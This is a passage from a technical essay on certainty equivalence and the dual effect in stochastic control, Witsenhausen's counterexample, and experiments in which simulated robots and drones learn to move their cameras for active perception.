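where $b$ is unknown, and the agent has two actions with which to keep $x$ near zero. In one case, the agent's prior for $b$ has mean 0 and variance 0.5. A certainty-equivalent controller takes $b$ to be exactly 0, so it concludes that its actions have a cost but no effect. It does nothing, and therefore never learns what $b$ is. Its average cost was 24.10. The best first action was 1.67, which reduced the cost to 17.60, partly because it revealed something about $b$ in time for the second action. Control theorists call this probing.

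Uncertainty can also favor a smaller action, because a large action multiplies any error in the estimate of $b$. In another case, the prior mean of $b$ was −0.5. The certainty-equivalent controller's first action was 5.30 and its average cost was 17.18, while the best controller's were 2.46 and 12.50. The estimate alone doesn't determine whether the controller should take a larger or smaller action, because that also depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

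### The 1974 theorem and its correction

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) looked for a general condition for certainty equivalence. They kept the linear dynamics and quadratic cost but allowed a nonlinear sensor. They proved that certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the actions have no dual effect on the variance of the estimation error.

The "if" half follows from the same argument as for the cart. The expected cost is the sum of two terms: the cost computed as if the estimate were the true state, and a term that depends on present and future error variances. If no action can change those variances, the second term is constant, so the certainty-equivalent action is best.

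To prove the "only if" half, Bar-Shalom and Tse assumed that the certainty-equivalent action is optimal for every weight $\rho$ on the action. This action changes with $\rho$, as in $-\hat x/(1+\rho)$. The part of the cost that comes from future uncertainty doesn't depend on the current $\rho$, so its minimum can't change as the action does. They concluded that this part can't depend on the action.

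Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found the error. If the estimate is 0, the certainty-equivalent action is 0 for every $\rho$. The cost of future uncertainty can then depend on the action, provided that this cost is lowest when the action is 0.

Their counterexample uses a sensor that reports nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. The state starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and each step adds noise with variance 1. At step 1 the agent has learned nothing, so its estimate and its certainty-equivalent action are both 0. At step 2 it learns the state's sign.

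How much the agent learns from the sign depends on its first action. If the action leaves the state centred on 0, both signs are equally likely and the report is as informative as possible. If the action pushes the state far to the right, the sensor almost always reports "positive", which the agent already expected. If each unit of action moves the state by one unit and the state does not otherwise change, the average error variance after the report is as follows.

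| First action | Average error variance at step 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.95 |

The action has a dual effect, but the action that is best for learning is also the certainty-equivalent action. Certainty equivalence therefore holds for all cost weights, and the "only if" half of the theorem is false.

The "if" half still holds, and Derpich and Yüksel extended it. Their condition requires the average error variance to be the same only across a set of policies that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. In their example, a sensor is exact while the state is within a certain range and noisy outside it. A violent action could push the state out of range, but the optimal controller always keeps it inside, so the engineer can still design the two parts separately.

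Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, found another way for certainty equivalence to hold despite a dual effect. Their agent observes $o = \theta a + \text{noise}$ and wants to learn the unknown number $\theta$. With noise variance 1, an action $a$ changes the variance of the agent's estimate of $\theta$ from $P$ to $P/(1 + P a^2)$. If $P = 1$, the variance stays at 1 when $a = 0$, falls to 0.5 when $a = 1$ and to 0.2 when $a = 2$.

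This learning is valuable only if it lowers the expected future cost. Let $J(m, P)$ be the future cost when the belief has mean $m$ and variance $P$. The researchers show that the action has no effect on the expected value of $J$ exactly when

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2},$$

which is a form of the heat equation from physics. For example, $J = m^2 + P$ satisfies it. This $J$ is the expected value of $\theta^2$, and an observation can't be expected to raise or lower that value in advance. The agent then has no reason to probe, however much it could learn. The result covers one decision at a time and doesn't establish that certainty equivalence is optimal for a whole run.

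Separate design may therefore fail when there is a dual effect, but it doesn't necessarily. An engineer also has to ask whether the extra knowledge would change later actions enough to justify acquiring it.

### When the encoder has memory

The 1974 theorem assumes a fixed sensor without memory. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) studies systems in which the engineer also designs an encoder. The encoder sees the state exactly but can send only a limited message at each step, such as one of three symbols. The controller remembers every symbol it has received, so it provides some of the memory that the recurrent encoder provides in R2D2.

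With a fixed encoder, the dual effect can matter a great deal. In one example, the state starts at 2 and the encoder reports whether the next state is below −1.6, between −1.6 and 1.6, or above 1.6. The certainty-equivalent action would bring the expected state to about 0.7, where the report would usually be "between". The best action brings it to only about 1.5, where "between" and "above" are both likely, so the controller learns more from the report.

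This incentive disappears if the engineer can choose any encoder and controller with memory. Rabi and colleagues prove that it is then optimal to combine a certainty-equivalent controller with an encoder that minimises a weighted sum of squared estimation errors. An action that moves the state by 3 units doesn't help estimation, because the encoder can move its thresholds by 3 units too and leave the error unchanged. The encoder design still depends on the control problem, which determines the weights on the errors, but the engineer can calculate those weights before designing the encoder.

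The argument fails if the encoder can't follow the state. Even when the underlying system is linear, separate design is no longer optimal in general if the thresholds must stay between −1 and 1, or if the controller may choose only from the actions −1, 0 and 1. Separate design can also be suboptimal if the controller has to hold its action constant until the encoder sends its next measurement.

Rabi and colleagues also describe two ways to build the optimal encoder. The first stores the controller's actual rule and subtracts the effect of the actions it produces, so no action can influence the estimation error. The second assumes that the controller follows the certainty-equivalent rule and subtracts the effect of the actions that rule would produce. The two encoders behave identically with the certainty-equivalent controller, but with a different controller the second subtracts the wrong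 actions. The second encoder therefore has a dual effect, yet the certainty-equivalent controller is still the best one for it, so the 1974 theorem doesn't extend to encoders with memory.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In the LQG problem, when the agent chooses an action, it still has all the information it used to choose its earlier ones. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) shows what can happen when this is not so, using a problem with two decision-makers. The first sees the state $x_0$ exactly and changes it to $x_1 = x_0 + a_1$, with a penalty of $k^2 a_1^2$. The second sees only $x_1$ plus noise with variance 1 and chooses an estimate $a_2$ of $x_1$, with a penalty of $(x_1 - a_2)^2$.

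The dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, as in the LQG problem. The second decision-maker doesn't know $x_0$, and this changes the form of the best solution. If it knew $x_0$, the total cost would be zero, because the first could leave the state alone and the second could match it exactly.

In the most studied case, $x_0$ has a standard deviation of 5 and $k = 0.2$. The best pair of linear rules has a cost of 0.96. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first decision-maker moves every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. The second can almost always tell the two values apart despite the noise, so nearly all of the total cost, about 0.404, comes from the first stage. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reduces the cost to 0.1712 with seven levels, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8.

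The first action conveys information by moving the state to one of several levels that the second decision-maker can recognise, which is called signalling. The best spacing between these levels depends on how noisy the second observation is, so an engineer can't design the first rule without considering the second.

Improving the rules one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Witsenhausen proved that if one rule is linear, possibly with a constant added, the best choice for the other rule has the same form. An engineer who starts with linear rules will therefore never find the two-level solution this way, even though its penalty is less than half as large.

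Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, settled when linear rules are optimal. These rules are optimal for every positive $k$ if the standard deviation of $x_0$ is at most 0.5. If it is 5, they are optimal only when $k$ is at least about 1.98, far above the classic case's $k = 0.2$. Where linear rules aren't optimal, Lu and Li prove that the first decision-maker's optimal rule can't consist of finitely many straight pieces or follow any of a broad class of other formulas, though such rules may still come close to the optimal cost.

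The two decision-makers can also be one agent at two different times, if its latent no longer contains what the agent saw at the first step. Such an agent may benefit from leaving itself a message in the world, for example by placing a block so that the block's position later indicates what to do next. An encoder that retains $x_0$ would make the message unnecessary.

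## Actions that choose the next observation: a simulated robot with a movable camera

In the two-door example, a controller that uses the belief state accepts a penalty of 0.1 to look before it opens a door. A robot with a movable camera faces this kind of choice at every step, and it may have to learn by trial and error that looking is worthwhile.

The roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy described this problem in 1988 under the name active perception. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) repeats her definition, "intelligent control strategies applied to the data acquisition process", where the strategy depends on how the system has interpreted the data so far. The paper gives the example of a robot that needs a knife to make a salad. If the knife is behind a bowl, a better image recogniser won't find it, so the robot has to change its viewpoint or move the bowl.

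If the encoder $E$ and controller $C$ are both fixed and memoryless, $C(E(o))$ is a policy on raw observations, even when its actions include moving the camera. But moving the camera lets the policy largely determine which observations it will receive, which affects both how an encoder learns and how an engineer can test the policy.

### A robot that has to find its goal

Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026), in *LEAP*, trained one policy to steer both the body and the camera of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot starts on unfamiliar terrain with pits and narrow crossings, and has to reach a goal whose location it doesn't know. The goal appears in the observation only when the camera points at it. Ten times a second, the policy sets the robot's forward speed, its turning rate, and the camera's pan and tilt speeds.

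No part of the reward depends on the camera. Let $\phi(x)$ be the cost of the cheapest safe path from position $x$ to the goal. At each step the robot earns the amount by which $\phi$ has fallen, divided by a constant $K$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(x_t)}{K} = \frac{\phi(x_0) - \phi(x_T)}{K}.$$

If the robot walks to the edge of a platform, looks down and walks back, its net progress reward is therefore zero. The detour lowers the robot's return only by taking time, through a penalty of 0.002 per step and the discounting of later rewards. A fall carries a penalty of 2.5, and reaching the goal earns a bonus of 1. Looking increases the return only if it leads to better decisions about where to walk.

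### Belief maps

A fixed procedure turns the camera's images into two belief maps, which the policy receives instead of the images. Each map is a grid centred on the robot that describes the ground around it. The fine map covers 3.2 by 3.2 metres in 10-centimetre cells, and the coarse map covers 19.2 by 19.2 metres in 60-centimetre cells.

The camera measures depth, so each pixel gives the distance $d$ to a surface in a known direction. If the camera is at position $c$ with pan and tilt angles $\eta$, and $u$ is the pixel's direction relative to the camera, then the surface point is at

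$$p = c + d\,R(\eta)\,u,$$

where $R(\eta)$ is the rotation that corresponds to the two angles. The procedure finds the cell that contains $p$ and updates that cell's average height and the spread of its heights. Each cell also has a count of the camera rays that have hit it, a count of the rays that have hit the goal there, and a trace of the robot's own path.

Suppose the camera is 0.8 metres above flat ground and measures a point on the ground 0.8 metres ahead, which is 1.13 metres from the camera and 45 degrees below the horizontal. If the camera tilts down by 30 degrees, the point appears below the centre of the image. If it tilts down by 60 degrees, the point appears above the centre. In both cases, the formula puts the point in the same cell at the same height. Moving the camera changes which cells receive new measurements, but not how a cell represents the ground.

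Before each update, the procedure discounts old evidence by multiplying the evidence in every cell by 0.93 on the fine map and 0.99 on the coarse map. At ten updates a second, this halves the old evidence in about one second on the fine map and seven seconds on the coarse map. A cell that receives no new measurements gradually returns to the starting assumption of flat ground with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The procedure also spreads a little uncertainty between neighbouring cells.

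In the terms used here, the map-building procedure is an encoder with a recurrent state and no learned parameters. The controller is a Transformer that reads the maps, the robot's motion and its recent actions. The encoder and controller together are a policy on the history, by the unrolling argument.

### Four ways to use the camera

Gökbakan and colleagues compared four versions of the system. In the first, the camera always points straight ahead and level. In the second, it sweeps from side to side and up and down on a fixed schedule. The third is LEAP, which learns to control the camera. The fourth can also move its camera but receives the true map of the terrain and the goal. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it on layouts not used in training, with 2,000 runs for each type of terrain. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

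| Terrain | Fixed gaze | Scripted sweep | Learned gaze | Full map given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 5.8 | 68.4 | 86.5 | 94.9 |
| Crests | 2.5 | 79.1 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| Pillars | 97.7 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Bridges | 36.6 | 85.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 |
| Decoys | 29.9 | 62.6 | 89.5 | 95.3 |
| Mean | 34.5 | 74.2 | 92.7 | 97.3 |

How much a movable camera helps depends heavily on the terrain. On crests, the robot has to cross sunken bridges that lie below a level camera's view, so it almost never succeeds with a fixed camera. Among pillars, the obstacles are at camera height and the camera turns with the body, so a fixed camera works nearly as well as one the robot has learned to aim.

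Sweeping did worse than a fixed gaze among the pillars because it repeatedly turned the camera away from the obstacles ahead. The size of this gap is uncertain because the sweep's score there varied by about 17 points between training runs. The maps' fast decay may also explain part of the sweep's general disadvantage. The sweep points the camera straight ahead only once every six seconds, and by then the fine map has lost about 99% of the evidence from the previous pass. With slower decay, the sweep might have come closer to the learned gaze.

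The policy with the full map had the same camera controls as LEAP, but it let the camera drift to a corner of its range and left it there. This is good evidence that LEAP moves its camera to gather information, rather than as a side effect of the network or the training method.

With the learned gaze, the robot ran out of time in 7.7% of runs when it started close to the goal, compared with 0.3% when it started far away. It fell about equally often in both cases. Gökbakan and colleagues explain that most training runs began far from the goal, so the policy learned to survey the terrain first. A nearby goal can be steeply above the camera, where the policy had rarely looked.

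In a second simulator, which models the robot's legs and their contact with the ground, the four versions succeeded in 38%, 79%, 92% and 94% of runs, ranking in the same order as in the first. The researchers did not test the system on a physical robot.

### Why a learned encoder might never get to see new views

Gökbakan and colleagues chose belief maps because they expect a learned image encoder to discourage the policy from moving the camera. An encoder trained on level views becomes fitted to them, and so does the controller that reads its latent. When the camera first points somewhere else, the latent is unreliable, the robot acts badly and the reward falls. The policy then learns to keep the camera where it was, so the encoder never receives the images it needs to improve.

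Suppose a robot succeeds in crossing a field of pits 40% of the time if it never looks down. If it does look down, it succeeds 90% of the time when the encoder represents the pits correctly and always falls when the encoder gets them wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that the encoder is right about a downward view. Looking down then gives a success rate of $0.9q$, which exceeds 40% only if $q$ is above about 0.44.

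An encoder that has trained mostly on level views might start at $q = 0.2$. Looking down would then succeed only 18% of the time, and training would make the controller look down less often. As with SAC+AE, the controller affects the encoder by choosing its training data, and here that choice keeps $q$ low.

But training can avoid this trap. Reinforcement learning usually begins with many random actions, which give the encoder some downward views. If these views raise $q$ above 0.44 before the policy stops looking down, the reward begins to favour looking down and the encoder gets more such views. An encoder already trained on varied images may start above this threshold. The risk of falling into the trap depends on how quickly the encoder learns and how long the policy explores.

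LEAP's results do not test this argument, because all four versions use belief maps. The versions differ in how they control the camera or in whether they receive the true map. A direct test would replace the belief maps with a learned image encoder and keep everything else the same.

### Robots that use learned image encoders

Some evidence supports the first step of the argument, that new views reduce performance. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested robot policies with the camera in positions not used in training. On the hardest task, which involved a headphone stand, a policy trained on several other camera positions succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts. Training the policy to act consistently across views raised this to 14. With this training, the robot also succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid. The paper attributes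 some failures to views from which depth is hard to judge, which could be a problem for any encoder.

The comparison closest to LEAP comes from Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*. They trained a simulated drone to fly through corridors with up to 30 obstacles. A pretrained, frozen encoder compressed each depth image. Some versions also received a map built by fixed geometry, and others could fly only in directions the camera showed. The table gives success rates with 30 obstacles.

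| Version | Fixed camera | Movable camera |
|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | 65.3% | 83.2% |
| Learned encoder, flight only in visible directions | 71.5% | 94.9% |
| Learned encoder and geometric map | 85.5% | 95.4% |

The movable camera helped even without the map, so the policy could learn to use the camera with a learned encoder. The map raised success further, but restricting the drone to visible directions, which leaves the encoder unchanged, worked almost as well. With a movable camera, the map may help mainly by keeping the drone out of space it has not seen, rather than by representing the world the same way from every angle.

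This is only a partial test, because a frozen encoder cannot become more closely fitted to the usual views during training. The reward also includes a penalty for unseen space close to the drone, which indirectly rewards the policy for looking around. Adding an explicit reward for seeing new space increased the share of the environment that the drone saw from 43.4% to 63.4%, but the success rate fell slightly, from 95.4% to 94.3%. This supports the decision to leave such a reward out of LEAP.

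*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest counterexample to a strong version of the argument, a simulated robot arm trained to pick up a cube. The arm's only camera is on its wrist and has a narrow view, so the arm often has to search for the cube first. The image encoder learned from the robot's own images. The 100 demonstrations came from a script that knew the cube's position and went straight to it, so they contained no deliberate searching. The policy still learned to scan the workspace and succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts.

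Several features of this experiment made the trap easier to avoid. A wrist camera changes its view whenever the arm moves, so even the scripted demonstrations included many viewpoints. During training, the critic received the cube's true position, which helped it identify good actions. The policy also had 900,000 steps of practice. For their searches with a real arm among shelves and cabinets, Hu and colleagues used DINOv2, a frozen image encoder already trained on a large image collection.

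Luo, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning*, also trained an image encoder from scratch. Their simulated humanoid learned to look left and right for an object out of view. But it received an extra reward for facing the object, so the experiment does not show that the task reward alone would have been enough to teach it to search.

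A result in *Eye, Robot* (Kerr, Hari and colleagues, 2025) fits the argument better. The researchers recorded people operating a robot arm while a camera filmed in all directions. A simulated eye could then look anywhere in the recording. One network learned to predict the operator's arm movements from what the eye saw, and another learned to direct the eye so that these predictions improved. The robot succeeded in putting a towel in a bucket in 72.2% of attempts if the researchers had first trained the eye to find objects, and in 62.1% without this training.

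Kerr and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the poor views an unprepared eye gives early in training, which is close to what Gökbakan and colleagues predict. However, each figure is uncertain by more than 13 percentage points, and the eye learned to search even without the preparation. When neither the towel nor the bucket was visible at the start, both versions succeeded 60% of the time. The image encoder was again a frozen DINOv2, so any misfit was in the networks that used its output.

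### Learning where to look from people

A robot that learns from demonstrations can avoid the trap, because the demonstrators choose the training views. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) put a camera on a flexible robot neck and had operators control it through a virtual-reality headset. The operators saw only what this camera showed, so they had to search, and their searches became part of the training data. Success was 45% higher on average with the movable camera than with cameras on the chest and wrists. Adding the wrist cameras to the movable one lowered success by about 18%, perhaps because they added little information and made overfitting more likely.

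Xiong and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with a network trained from scratch on three-dimensional points. The policy using the point-based network often reached for an empty part of a shelf. This suggests that prior training on varied images helps when the view keeps changing, but the two networks also received different kinds of input.

The policy in *Vision in Action* has no memory. It receives the current image and the positions of the neck, arms and grippers, so on each call it acts as a policy on raw observations. Active perception therefore does not require memory, although Xiong and colleagues note that their robot cannot remember which places it has already searched.

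In *Act, Sense, Act*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a whole vision-language model, including its image encoder, on recordings of people and robots. Their humanoid had to find objects that were out of view, inside a cabinet or under a bowl, and to bring some objects closer for precise work. It succeeded in 83.3% of attempts on average with a memory of the last five seconds, and in 40.7% without it. None of the four existing methods tested exceeded 16.7%.

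The human recordings contributed much of this success. With a larger set of robot data, the model succeeded in 42.7% of attempts without human recordings and in 87.3% with them. *ActiveMimic* (2026) reports a similar effect in a shelf-restocking task. After training on video from cameras worn by people, the robot placed the item correctly in 24 of 27 attempts, compared with 6 without that training. With its head camera blanked out, the trained robot succeeded in only 1 attempt.

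These studies show that learned encoders and movable cameras can work well together if the training data includes useful views from the start. They provide little evidence about an encoder that must learn from scratch, without demonstrations, from a camera that moves only when the policy moves it. The argument of Gökbakan and colleagues is most plausible in that case, which none of these experiments isolates.

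### Why agreement on recordings is not enough

Camera control also makes it harder to compare policies using recorded data. Suppose an engineer compares two new policies that can move the camera, using recordings from a robot whose camera always pointed level. Both policies tilt the camera down for every recorded image, so they agree perfectly on the recordings, which contain no images from a tilted camera.

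When either policy controls the robot, its first action brings the ground into view, and the recordings contain no views of the ground. The robot may then walk around the pits under one policy and into them under the other.

We can calculate how much agreement on recordings guarantees. Let $A$ and $B$ be two memoryless policies that give the same action probabilities for every recorded observation. Let $p$ be the probability that a run of $A$ includes at least one observation that is not in the recordings. Until the first such observation, both policies behave in the same way, so $p$ is the same for $B$. Their success rates $S_A$ and $S_B$ can differ only because of runs that leave the recordings:

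$$\lvert S_A - S_B \rvert \le p.$$

If only 1% of runs reach an observation outside the recordings, the success rates differ by at most one percentage point. In the camera example, every run does so at the second step, so $p = 1$ and one policy could succeed every time while the other always fails. For policies with memory, the same reasoning applies to recorded histories instead of single observations. Real images almost never repeat exactly, so an engineer must also assume that each policy acts similarly on similar images.

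Any action that affects later observations can lead to observations that the recordings don't contain, but a camera movement often does so immediately. Recordings in all directions, like those of Kerr and colleagues, reduce the problem because they contain the view for any direction of gaze. But they don't show what the camera would see from a different position, for example after moving around an obstacle. The arm in the recording also follows the operator's movements, whatever the policy predicts.

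Kerr and colleagues observed one consequence, which they call blind grasping. The robot sometimes looked left, saw no towel and reached for an average position on the right. This matched the recordings well, because few of them showed the towel near the edges of the workspace. On the real robot, the hand missed the towel.

Collecting new data from the policy's own runs removes the gap in the observations, but the training signal also has to reward looking. Hu and colleagues trained a second policy for the cube task to imitate a teacher that was always given the cube's position and so never demonstrated searching. Although the policy trained on data from its own runs, its success rate levelled off at about 80%. It learned to move to the centre of the workspace, and it failed when the cube was in a corner outside the camera's view.

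The most direct way to compare the policies is to let each control its own camera in the same environments, as Gökbakan and colleagues did. The choice of environments still matters, because if they had tested only among pillars, they would have found the fixed and learned gazes almost equivalent and missed the near-total failure of the fixed gaze on crests.
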